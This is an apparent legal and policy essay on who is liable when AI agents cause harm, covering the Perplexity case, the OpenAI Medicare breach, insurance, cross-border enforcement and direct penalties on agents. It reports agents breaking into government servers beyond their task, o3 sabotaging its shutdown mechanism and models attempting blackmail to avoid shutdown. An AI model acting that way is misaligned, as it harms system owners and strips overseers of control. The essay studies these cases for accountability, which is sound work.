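In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court considered who "accesses" a website when an AI agent visits it. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stay away from Amazon's site while the case continued, but the appeals court lifted that order on 4 August 2026.

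The court relied on how Comet works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court held that this word means a person. It considered the assistant a tool, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the CFAA or California's similar law.

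The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals for having an AI agent shop for them. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports Amazon's argument that the ruling left website owners less able to set terms for potentially destructive AI agents. A software trade association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, saying the judges had overlooked evidence that Perplexity controlled the assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused to reconsider on 10 September, and the case went back to the trial court.

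The reasoning is convincing for a user who sends an AI agent to a shop where she has an account. But if the café owner's AI agent worked through her browser, the same reasoning implies that she accessed the roaster's computer, though she never meant to break in. The deployer may have designed the AI agent badly, but the deployer accessed nothing under this reasoning. Oddly, the roaster might then have no CFAA claim against anyone, even though the AI agent used a leaked password to get in.

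Cases in which no user gave an instruction are even less like the one the court decided. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing its own AI agents on its own systems, without instructions from any customer. If AI agents are tools, OpenAI is the obvious party to treat as having accessed Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI could say that it intended the agents to attack only the test's targets. A claimant might answer that a company acts knowingly if it learns that its agents keep entering other people's systems and still runs them in the same way. One of OpenAI's teams had seen AI agents reach the internet in late May, which would support that answer, but no court has yet decided whether such knowledge is enough.

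The court limited its decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Such claims can succeed when a CFAA claim fails. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, which won an important CFAA ruling after copying data from LinkedIn but later accepted a $500,000 judgment because it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The roaster has no such agreement with the café owner.

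### Proposals in Congress

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would close part of this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable under the CFAA if they knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack. Both could face civil and criminal liability, and federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them.

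It makes little sense to ask whether software was reckless. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which Hawley attributes the recklessness to companies that design AI agents and users who deploy them. On that reading, the café owner would probably not be liable for asking a shopping agent to find beans. The developer might be liable if its own tests had shown that the agent used leaked passwords. The words "had reason to know" matter because without them a developer could avoid liability by not testing.

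Krishnan reports that at the September hearing Hawley called for developers to be strictly liable, as other manufacturers are. Hawley's bill is less strict, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, whatever its AI agents did. In a case like OpenAI's, the developer's knowledge would be easy to prove, because the company was testing its AI agents' hacking ability. The parties would argue about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

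The bill has not become law, and Hawley disagrees with the White House and much of his own party on the issue. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and his administration prefers voluntary commitments that it calls "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, objected at the hearing that companies could simply decide to stop being morally bound. Without a new statute, victims must rely on existing laws on negligence, product liability, unfair practices and hacking.

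### How large must the penalty be?

A successful lawsuit compensates one victim, but whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful depends on how much they expect to pay relative to all the harm they cause, including harm that nobody traces to them.

Suppose an AI agent causes harm of $100 million, and there is a one-in-four chance that someone identifies the company responsible, proves the case and collects. If the company pays only for the harm, it expects to pay $25 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $30 million on preventing a loss of $100 million. To make the expected payment equal the harm, the sanction has to be the harm divided by the probability of enforcement:

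**F = H/p = $100 million/0.25 = $400 million**

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell used this formula in a 1998 article to explain when courts should award punitive damages on top of compensation. Here the punitive part would be $300 million. US constitutional law would probably allow that, since the Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should usually stay below ten times the compensation. But courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a company that was only careless would pay $100 million in compensation, a quarter of the formula's total.

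A company worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, whether a court orders it to pay $100 million or $400 million. If the chance of enforcement is one in four, its expected loss is $12.5 million, and it would let a certain harm of $100 million happen rather than spend more than that on prevention. Fear for its reputation would add little incentive if the company expected to close anyway.

This problem is most serious for small deployers, companies set up to hold few assets, and people who run openly available models themselves. A large developer can pay for most incidents, but a catastrophe could bankrupt it too. In a 2024 article, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller incidents that nearly became catastrophes, while the developer can still pay. This would give developers a reason to worry about harms too large to compensate. However,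 a court would have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that didn't occur, and experts could disagree by a factor of a thousand.

Penalties other than money don't depend on a company's wealth. Murphy has said his bill would make the heads of AI companies face prison for the harm they cause. Prison can deter an executive whose company has no assets, but a prosecutor has to prove the executive's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which will be difficult when hundreds of employees contributed to an AI agent. A court can also order a company to stop using an AI agent before it causes more harm.

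### Strict liability, insurance and bonds

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. The roaster would no longer need to prove what a careful deployer would have done. The deployer would also have a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of, and to withdraw an AI agent that remains too dangerous. But the roaster would still have to identify the AI agent, prove that it caused the damage and find a defendant with money.

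US courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Typically the activity must pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care, and must not be in common use. A shopping agent meets neither condition. An unreleased model in a hacking test is a better candidate for strict liability, although the damage at Hugging Face was to computer systems rather than to people.

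A legislature would also have to choose who pays. If the developer of a general-purpose model is strictly liable for everything people do with it, the developer pays for the mistakes of careless deployers. If only the deployer is liable, the developer has less reason to fix a faulty model. A workable rule would let the victim sue the deployer first and let the deployer recover from the developer when a fault in the model caused the harm. For openly available models, the deployer is often a private user with little money, so strict liability alone would leave many victims uncompensated.

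Compulsory insurance addresses the lack of money. It can also make a small company more careful, if the insurer can see what precautions the company takes. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $400,000 a year reduces this chance to 0.2 per cent. The safeguard prevents $800,000 of expected harm a year, so the company should buy it. The table shows what the company worth $50 million would pay on average, assuming an insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

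| Company's position | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Saving | Does it pay to buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, one-in-four chance of enforcement | $125,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Insured for $100 million, one-in-four chance | $250,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Insured for $100 million, three-in-four chance | $750,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
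| Insured for a $400 million sanction, one-in-four chance | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | Yes |

In this example, insurance for the harm alone is not enough to make the company buy the safeguard, because three quarters of victims never collect. The company would buy it if the sanction were four times the harm, or if better records made enforcement much more likely. Better records are probably the more realistic option, since California and some other states do not let companies insure against punitive damages.

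An insurer that charges every company the same premium reduces the incentive to take care, because careless companies pay no more than careful ones. To set the right premium, insurers need data on how often each kind of AI agent causes harm, and little exists yet. They also have reason to be wary, because one faulty model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a legislature made insurance compulsory, insurers might refuse to sell it, or small deployers might be unable to afford it.

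AI developers could pool their liability, as US nuclear operators do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. The Act caps their total liability, which keeps the risk insurable but leaves the largest losses to the victims or the government. A similar pool would give each AI developer a reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their accidents. But the pool might also help established companies keep out new competitors.

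A bond is simpler than insurance because no one has to estimate a premium. The company deposits money, or has a bank guarantee it, before putting an AI agent to work, and victims can claim against it. US law requires surface coal mining companies to post bonds so that money is available to restore the land if they go bankrupt. A company that deposits its own money also has a clear reason to avoid claims against it.

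The main difficulty is setting the bond's size. A deposit of $1 million would cover the roaster's loss but little of a $100 million harm, and many small companies could not raise even $1 million. Bonds therefore suit AI agents that can cause frequent, moderate losses, such as those that spend other people's money. Insurance is better at spreading the cost of rare, very large harms. Since no payment afterwards would be enough for such harms, regulators could also require proof that a safeguard works before anyone uses the AI agent.

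### Contracts that move the loss to customers

Companies can use contracts to change who ultimately bears a loss. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

The roaster never agreed to those terms, so they do not prevent it from suing the provider. But a contract may also require the customer to reimburse the provider for claims by outsiders. If the roaster won $80,000 from the provider, the provider could then demand that amount from the café owner. This works only while customers can pay, and a provider that owed $100 million could recover very little of it from a café.

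Such a clause makes sense when the customer controls the risk. A hospital that gives an AI agent access to every patient's record, against the provider's advice, should arguably pay for the resulting harm. Customers could demand a lower price for accepting the loss, which would reduce the earnings of a provider with a dangerous product, but the café owner is unlikely to demand the right discount because she cannot estimate how often her AI agent will use a leaked password. As with the order for the grinder, making her pay gives the provider less reason to be careful, especially if every provider uses the same terms.

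The EU's directive does not let a manufacturer exclude or limit its liability to an injured consumer by contract. A similar rule protecting small business customers would be reasonable when the fault lies in the model. Large customers can negotiate for themselves and often know more about how they will use an AI agent than the provider does.

### Could heavy liability do more harm than good?

A company that pays for all the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit may abandon useful work. Suppose an AI agent for medical research brings society $30 million in benefits and causes $10 million in expected harm, but its developer earns only $5 million from it. Under full liability the developer expects to lose $5 million, so it withdraws the agent even though the agent does more good than harm. The developer can avoid this loss by charging more if the people who benefit are its customers,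 but not if they are patients who never pay it.

In the 1980s, lawsuits led several US manufacturers to stop producing childhood vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 by setting up a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, that compensates injured children without a finding of fault. Liability doesn't always discourage innovation, though. In a 1993 study of US manufacturers, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs went with more spending on research, and that only very high costs went with less. This is limited evidence about AI agents, which differ from manufactured goods, but it suggests that the amount of liability matters more than whether there is any.

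Lower liability leaves the people who are harmed to bear more of the loss. If the deployer doesn't compensate the roaster, the roaster is in effect subsidising the café owner's search for cheap beans. A government that wants to support medical research can fund it directly instead of leaving the cost with whoever happens to be harmed.

The objection about concealment is harder to answer, because raising the sanction to make up for weak enforcement gives companies more reason to weaken enforcement further, for instance by keeping fewer logs. A company that lowers the chance of enforcement from one in four to one in eight saves $50 million on average if the sanction is $400 million, but only $12.5 million if it is $100 million.

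Other developers could wrongly conclude from OpenAI's experience that disclosing less is safer. The company published a technical report and let outsiders investigate, and California's complaint now relies partly on its admission that it lost control of its AI agents at least 80 times. But California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI denies stonewalling. If a court accepts the state's account, withholding evidence could also count against the company.

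The law can encourage disclosure by reducing what companies pay if they report themselves. If a company that stays silent has a one-in-four chance of paying $400 million, silence costs it $100 million on average. It does better to report the harm promptly if it would then pay only $95 million. The victims are then certain to receive most of their compensation, and nobody has to spend years investigating. The company worth $50 million can lose no more than that, so silence costs it only $12.5 million on average, and it will report only if it would pay less than that amount. An insurer could change this calculation by refusing to cover any incident the company had concealed.

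## How can a court or regulator reach a principal in another country?

The coffee roaster may know whose AI agent corrupted its database and have a good claim, but still collect nothing because the people it wants to sue and their money are abroad. Suppose the roaster is in Spain and keeps its order database on a rented server in India. The café owner who wanted cheap beans lives in Canada. An English company deployed her AI agent, and a Californian company developed the model.

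The roaster needs a court that will hear the case, a law that makes somebody liable, evidence from several countries, and often a second court that will take the defendant's money. Two treaties might help. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its members to enforce many of one another's civil judgments, and the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to make hacking a crime and help one another investigate it.

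| Who or what | Where | Hague Judgments Convention | Budapest Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roaster (victim) | Spain | Member, through the EU | Member |
| Deployer | England | Member since July 2025 | Member |
| Café owner (user) | Canada | Not a member | Member |
| Developer | California | The US signed in 2022 but has not ratified | Member |
| Server | India | Not a member | Not a member |

### Which court may hear the claim

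Each country mostly decides for itself when its courts will hear a case against a foreigner. Spanish courts accept claims over a harmful event in Spain, even if the defendant has never been there. The deployer could reply that the event happened in India, where the data was. The EU's Court of Justice makes a similar distinction in cross-border disputes within the EU, where a claimant can sue in the place where the damage first occurred but not wherever it later feels the financial loss. The roaster's best answer is that its business runs on the database and the business is in Spain. That is a good argument, but making it costs money before the court considers what the AI agent did.

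The roaster could avoid this argument by suing the deployer in England or the developer in California, since courts have power over companies based in their territory. An American court may still refuse to hear a foreign claimant's case. In 1981 the US Supreme Court allowed a judge to dismiss claims against American manufacturers over a plane crash in Scotland, because a Scottish court was better placed to hear them.

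### Whose law applies

A court sometimes applies another country's law. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, courts generally judge wrongs outside contract by the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the defendant acted elsewhere. The United Kingdom kept this rule when it left the EU. A Spanish and an English judge would therefore both apply Spanish law to the deployer's conduct if they agreed that the damage occurred in Spain. If they decided that it occurred at the server in India, they would apply Indian law unless the case had a much closer connection with another country.

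Procedure still follows the court's own rules, so the choice of court affects how much evidence the roaster can demand and who pays the lawyers. The café owner's contract with the deployer may be governed by English law, but the roaster never agreed to it.

### How to get evidence from abroad

The deployer's logs are in England, the developer's test results are in California, and the server's access records are in India. Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, the Spanish court can send each country a formal request for evidence, which often takes months. England won't act on a request for every document about password misuse, so the roaster would have to name particular documents. That is hard when it doesn't know what the deployer keeps. Canada never joined the convention, so a request for the café owner's messages would depend on Canadian courts' willingness to help.

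A US federal court can order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for use in a foreign lawsuit, and the roaster can apply for the order itself. The judge can refuse or narrow the request, but applying is probably the roaster's best way to get the developer's test results.

By then the deployer may have deleted its logs. To prevent this, the Budapest Convention lets police in one member country ask another to have data preserved quickly, for at least 60 days, while they prepare a full request. Each member keeps a contact point open day and night. However, the convention is for criminal investigations, so the roaster would first have to persuade the Spanish police to open one. The convention's basic hacking offence also requires intentional access, and perhaps nobody intended the AI agent to enter the database. The convention does not cover the Indian server.

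### Whether another court will enforce the judgment

If the Spanish court awards the roaster $80,000 against the deployer, which owns nothing in Spain, the roaster must ask an English court to enforce the judgment. Under the Hague Judgments Convention, the English judge may not reconsider who was at fault, but must check that the case had one of several listed connections with Spain. For a wrong other than a breach of contract, the listed connection requires that the claim concern death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, and that the act that directly caused the harm occurred in Spain. A corrupted database is probably not tangible property, and the deployer can argue that it acted only in England.

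The judgment would also qualify if the claim arose from the work of a Spanish branch, or if the deployer had argued its case in Spain without disputing the court's jurisdiction. The deployer's lawyers will therefore advise it to ignore the Spanish proceedings. The older English case law does not help the roaster either, because it generally requires the defendant to have been present in the foreign country or to have accepted its court's authority.

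The convention leaves out other claims that AI agents might give rise to, including claims about privacy, defamation and intellectual property. It also lets a court refuse to enforce any part of an award that goes beyond the claimant's actual loss, such as punitive damages. A claimant therefore can't rely on the convention to collect the multiplied sanctions that would make up for weak enforcement.

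The roaster would do better to sue in England from the start. But if it must spend an unrecoverable $50,000 on foreign lawyers and experts, the case is worth bringing only if its chance of winning and collecting exceeds 62.5 per cent. A deployer whose victims are all abroad and have lost modest sums can therefore expect few lawsuits, which lowers *p* in the condition for honesty.

The café owner may be the easiest to reach, although she had the least control over the software. In most of Canada, courts enforce a foreign judgment if the foreign court had a real and substantial connection with the dispute. In *Beals v. Saldivar* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada enforced a Florida judgment against an Ontario couple who had sold a plot of land there for $8,000 and then failed to defend a lawsuit over it. With interest, they owed about C$800,000. A café owner who ignored court papers from Spain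 could end up in the same position.

California also enforces foreign court judgments for money, provided the foreign court had a fair basis for authority over the defendant. A developer with many Spanish customers would find it harder to deny a Spanish court's authority than one with none. But California's statute excludes fines and other penalties. Courts in most countries also refuse to enforce foreign public law, and the Hague convention doesn't cover administrative matters. A regulator that fines a company with no local assets may therefore find no foreign court that will enforce the fine.

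### The Medicare case

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without a password. It read parts of internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

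OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. The parliamentary documents put it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in California.

OpenAI's security staff had identified the incident by 11 or 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, the company emailed Services Australia at an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Agency staff read the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

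At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited to learn more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thought it better to tell victims early, even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

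The government had already ordered a review. Its *Terms of Reference*, which the prime minister's department (PM&C) published on 24 September, included, among other things, the question of whether existing offences, penalties and means of enforcement could deter such incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes recommendations to "consider" compulsory, time-limited reporting and to explore an offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it.

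Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also announced plans for a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

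Nobody has penalised OpenAI in Australia over the incident, although some experts in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) demanded a prosecution. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an automated news digest, reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The digest also states that the AI agent broke no current law, but it cites no finding to support this, and the government has published none.

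### What Australia could compel

Australia's hacking offences can apply to conduct abroad if it has a result in Australia, though prosecuting a foreign company for conduct wholly abroad requires the attorney-general's consent. Proving fault is the larger obstacle, because the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend the access, and the law attributes crimes to a company mainly through its employees, agents and officers, not its software.

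Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention and have a bilateral treaty on criminal matters. Either might have produced evidence, but Australia couldn't use them without a criminal investigation. A newer agreement lets Australian police order American communications and cloud companies to hand over data directly in serious cases. It forbids orders that target American companies, so the police could not have used it against OpenAI. Since the victim was a government agency, the lack of a crime report seems to have been partly the government's own choice.

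The government could compel its own agencies to keep their records and repair their systems, and parliament could call ministers to account, but the government could only request most of what it needed from OpenAI. No Australian law required the company to report the breach, and Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report, notes that disclosure was at the companies' discretion. OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence but could choose what to supply. Kwon travelled from the United States to the hearing, but a parliamentary summons would have had little force against him if he had stayed in California.

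Australia could still have sued for its repair costs, in its own courts or in California. The sum would probably have been small, and OpenAI could easily have paid it. The company cooperated mainly because it wanted to keep doing business in Australia and to be trusted there, a motive closer to the reputation mechanism than to a legal one.

Under a failure-to-prevent offence, prosecutors would not have to prove that somebody at OpenAI intended the break-in. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, and a company accused of it must show that it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribe. A failure-to-prevent offence for break-ins would not by itself make a Californian court collect an Australian fine. A duty to report would also work only once the developer had detected the breach, which took OpenAI almost two months.

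### How to make a foreign company answerable at home

A country can avoid most of these difficulties if it gets the foreign company to place something within its reach. The EU's AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years and give regulators information on request. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking its duties under the Act, it must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why. Foreign suppliers of high-risk systems will also need representatives.

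A regulator can question the representative, but the Act does not require the representative to hold money for the developer's victims. The Act also does not require many companies to appoint one. The English deployer would not need a representative because its shopping agent is not high-risk, and developers of openly available models are exempt unless the model is among the most powerful. An unreleased model like the one that entered the Medicare website would not trigger the duty, because nobody had put it on the market.

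EU product liability law goes further for injured consumers, who can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A representative that may have to pay will want to know whether the product is safe, and will probably charge more for a risky client. The roaster still can't claim, because it is a business.

Access to a market gives the company itself a reason to obey. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, so about four weeks later it restored the service with new privacy information and age checks, without the authority needing an American court.

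The more a foreign company earns in a country, the larger the fine that country can make it pay by threatening to exclude it from the market. Venice had similar leverage over its merchants, who stood to lose future profits if it excluded them from trade. If a developer makes a profit of $50 million a year in Australia and its discount factor is 0.9, its future business there is worth 0.9 × 50/0.1 = $450 million today. It would rather pay any fine below that amount than leave for good. A deployer with the same discount factor that earns $100,000 a year there would leave rather than pay more than $900,000. Someone who runs an openly available model at home and sells nothing in Australia would lose nothing by being excluded.

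A court can threaten a foreign principal more credibly if the principal has local assets, because it can freeze a bank account or seize equipment without foreign help. According to Information Age, Australian security agencies want companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in the country so that the government gains "access and influence". A data centre would be expensive to abandon, and an Australian court could order the people who run it to preserve its logs. But a company that fears such orders may build elsewhere, or put the data centre in a subsidiary that owns little and holds no records of what its parent does.

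A government can also act through the firms that a foreign company depends on. In 2006 the United States required banks and card networks to block payments to illegal gambling websites, many of which operated from countries that would not shut them down. PartyGaming, one of the largest operators, stopped taking American customers as soon as the president signed the law. A similar rule could require payment firms to block payments to an AI shopping service that ignores judgments against it, and a court or regulator could order a cloud company to stop hosting the service.

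Intermediaries have little reason to defend a customer who brings them small fees and a large legal risk, so they may cut off lawful services too. The affected company should at least be able to challenge the order quickly. Blocking payments would also not have helped with the Medicare breach, because the AI agent was not selling anything.

Brazil used several of these methods together in 2024. The social network X had refused to obey court orders to block accounts and had closed its Brazilian office. Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes ordered X blocked nationwide because it had no legal representative in Brazil. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet service that X's owner, Elon Musk, controls through a different company. In September the court took 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from the two companies' accounts. X appointed a representative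 and paid its remaining fines, and the judge lifted the ban in October.

The pressure worked, but it also fell on Starlink's other investors, who had no part in X's conduct. X's supporters regarded the original orders as censorship. A method that lets a court reach a reckless AI developer abroad would work equally well for a government that wants a foreign company to silence the government's critics.

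### When a town answered for its merchants

Medieval courts took innocent people's goods much more systematically. Greif calls this the "community responsibility system" and argues that it supported trade between strangers in much of Europe before states could enforce contracts across borders.

Suppose a Florentine buys wool in London on credit for 100 pounds and goes home without paying. The seller complains to a London court, which asks the authorities in Florence to make the buyer pay. If they refuse, the London court seizes the goods of any Florentines in the city and holds the goods until Florence settles the debt. A charter that Henry I is said to have granted to London in the twelfth century allowed its citizens to take goods in this way from the town or county of a debtor who would not pay.

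The seller only had to know that the buyer was from Florence, which other Florentines in London could confirm. He did not need to know the buyer's character or expect to meet him again. The merchants who lost their goods would then demand action in Florence, where the buyer had his house, family and business. The system replaced a foreigner's nearly hopeless claim with one that the buyer's neighbours had good reason to pursue.

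This could work even if a court cared only about its own town's merchants. Suppose Florentine merchants earn 60 pounds a year from trade with London. With a discount factor of 0.9, that trade is worth 0.9 × 60/0.1 = 540 pounds to them. If Florence protects the defaulter, he keeps 100 pounds, but the other merchants lose goods of the same value and may lose the trade as well. Florence therefore does better to make him pay. London has a similar reason not to invent debts, because Florence can seize Londoners' goods in return. The threat fails if the trade between two towns is worth little compared with the disputed sum.

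The system combined reputation with law. Each town's reputation depended on how it treated foreign creditors, and its courts used force to protect that reputation. According to Greif, the Maghribi traders punished a cheat by refusing to deal with him. Under the town system, the cheat's innocent fellow townsmen suffered first, which gave them a reason to discipline him.

Greif argues that the system declined in the late thirteenth century partly because of its own success. As trade and towns grew, a merchant could more easily lie about where he came from, and his neighbours found it harder to watch what he did. Rich merchants had the most to lose from seizures and could get credit on their own names, so they no longer wanted to be liable for everyone else's debts. Disputes over whether a debt was genuine could also interrupt trade between whole towns.

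Whether a better system replaced this practice depended on how far the state's power reached. In 1275 an English statute forbade seizing people's goods within the kingdom for debts they neither owed nor had guaranteed. Statutes of 1283 and 1285 let a creditor register a debt before a public official, then have the debtor's goods sold or the debtor imprisoned if he didn't pay. The English king's officers could reach debtors in every town, but no ruler had that power over all the Italian cities, and seizures between them continued for longer.

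Historians agree that courts seized the goods of debtors' compatriots, but disagree about how much trade depended on it. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that these reprisals began at the Champagne fairs only after the fairs had flourished for decades, and that they supplemented the public courts that judged individual debtors. They also stress that merchants sought exemptions from liability for other people's debts. Greif can reply that towns would not have negotiated so carefully over a practice that didn't matter. Both interpretations fit many of the same treaties and charters. There is good evidence that reprisals gave towns a reason to act against defaulters, but weaker evidence that long-distance trade could not have grown without reprisals.

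A modern government that copied the practice directly might seize other American companies' property until the United States made OpenAI pay. Those companies have no power over OpenAI, and the United States would probably retaliate. Countries that accept the principle of individual responsibility would also consider the seizure unjust.

A voluntary version would avoid some of these problems. A country could admit foreign AI agents only if their deployers belonged to an association that promised to pay any judgment a member left unpaid. The English deployer's fellow members would have to pay the roaster, so they would have reason to inspect the deployer's safeguards before admitting it and to make it repay them. The association would need assets in Spain and the power to expel members. The arrangement would still not protect anyone from an AI agent whose operator never joined.

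## Should the law impose duties and penalties on AI agents themselves?

Lawsuits, fines and court orders control an AI agent indirectly, through the people who develop, deploy or use it. This works less well when those people neither foresaw what the agent did nor had a reasonable way to prevent it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who hires no staff, gives a team of AI agents initial instructions, and then lets them run the company unsupervised. The paper points out that it would be hard to hold the founder vicariously liable (liable for someone else's wrong), and that AI agents are not legal persons. If an agent defrauds a customer, the customer may be able to sue only the company, which may have no money.

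However, principals can rarely claim that they foresaw nothing. As Blycha and colleagues explain, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. AI agents are already known to have exceeded their instructions and done irreversible damage, so a deployer can't excuse the next case by saying that its details were unpredictable. Strict liability would cover many of the remaining cases because it doesn't depend on foresight. That still leaves principals who are out of reach or judgment-proof, and harms that even a careful principal could avoid only by using AI agents less.

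### Giving an AI agent something to lose

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must also penalise AI agents directly. They imagine a Walmart employee going on a murderous rampage when the law can punish only Walmart. The company should pay if it ignored warnings, but it usually can't know what an employee is planning, and watching everyone all day would cost too much. The employee knows his own plans and can choose not to carry them out. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents are in a similar position to the employee, because people delegate to them precisely to avoid reviewing every decision.

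The comparison assumes that an AI agent has goals of its own. Developers train a model by rewarding it for helpful and harmless answers, and for solving problems with solutions a computer can check. The model generalises from this training in ways that nobody fully controls. Its goals on a particular job also depend on the deployer's instructions, the user's request and whatever it comes across while working. A penalty only has to make harmful conduct a worse way of reaching the agent's goal, so Arbel and colleagues don't need to claim that AI agents are conscious or feel fear, and they don't.

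The A-corp, a proposed company run by AI agents, is meant to make it possible to penalize the agents themselves. The agents need the company's money to pay for computing power, so a court that takes the money makes their goals harder to reach, whatever those goals are.

Suppose the café owner's AI agent works through an A-corp that holds $50,000. By reading the coffee roaster's private price lists, it could save $5,000, but the intrusion would do $80,000 of damage. If the roaster has a one-in-four chance of proving its case and taking everything the A-corp has, the expected loss is $12,500, and the AI agent does better to leave the lists alone. If the A-corp holds only $10,000, the expected loss is $2,500, which is less than the saving, so the agent does better to read them. Leaving aside future business, the A-corp must hold at least G/p (the gain divided by the probability of losing the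 case), or $20,000, for the penalty to deter.

This works only if the A-corp's money serves the AI agent's goals, and the human owner may prefer to take it out as dividends. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that an owner might let successful AI agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. That salary would be the rent R in the condition for honesty. But an owner who could get the same work without the salary would have little reason to pay it.

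Strict liability would give an owner a reason to choose a safer model or use AI agents less even when preventing the harm would have been impracticable, so the claim that liability gives her no incentive in such cases is overstated.

### Would current AI agents respond?

A penalty can deter an AI agent only if its goals last long enough for the penalty to affect them. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models' preferences become more consistent as the models get larger. But Ariba Khan and colleagues found the same year that small changes in how they presented a question could change the preferences a model expressed.

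Arbel and colleagues' account of training also creates a difficulty for them. If an AI agent's goals depend on its prompt and surroundings, its owner can't fully control it, but a fine imposed two years later may not influence it either. Developers can also change a model's behaviour much faster than a court can decide a case. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it reinforced users' negative emotions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

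There is better evidence that AI agents react to the prospect of loss, though not always by behaving well. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models change their choices as the expected penalty changes. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. In simulations by Anthropic, some models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

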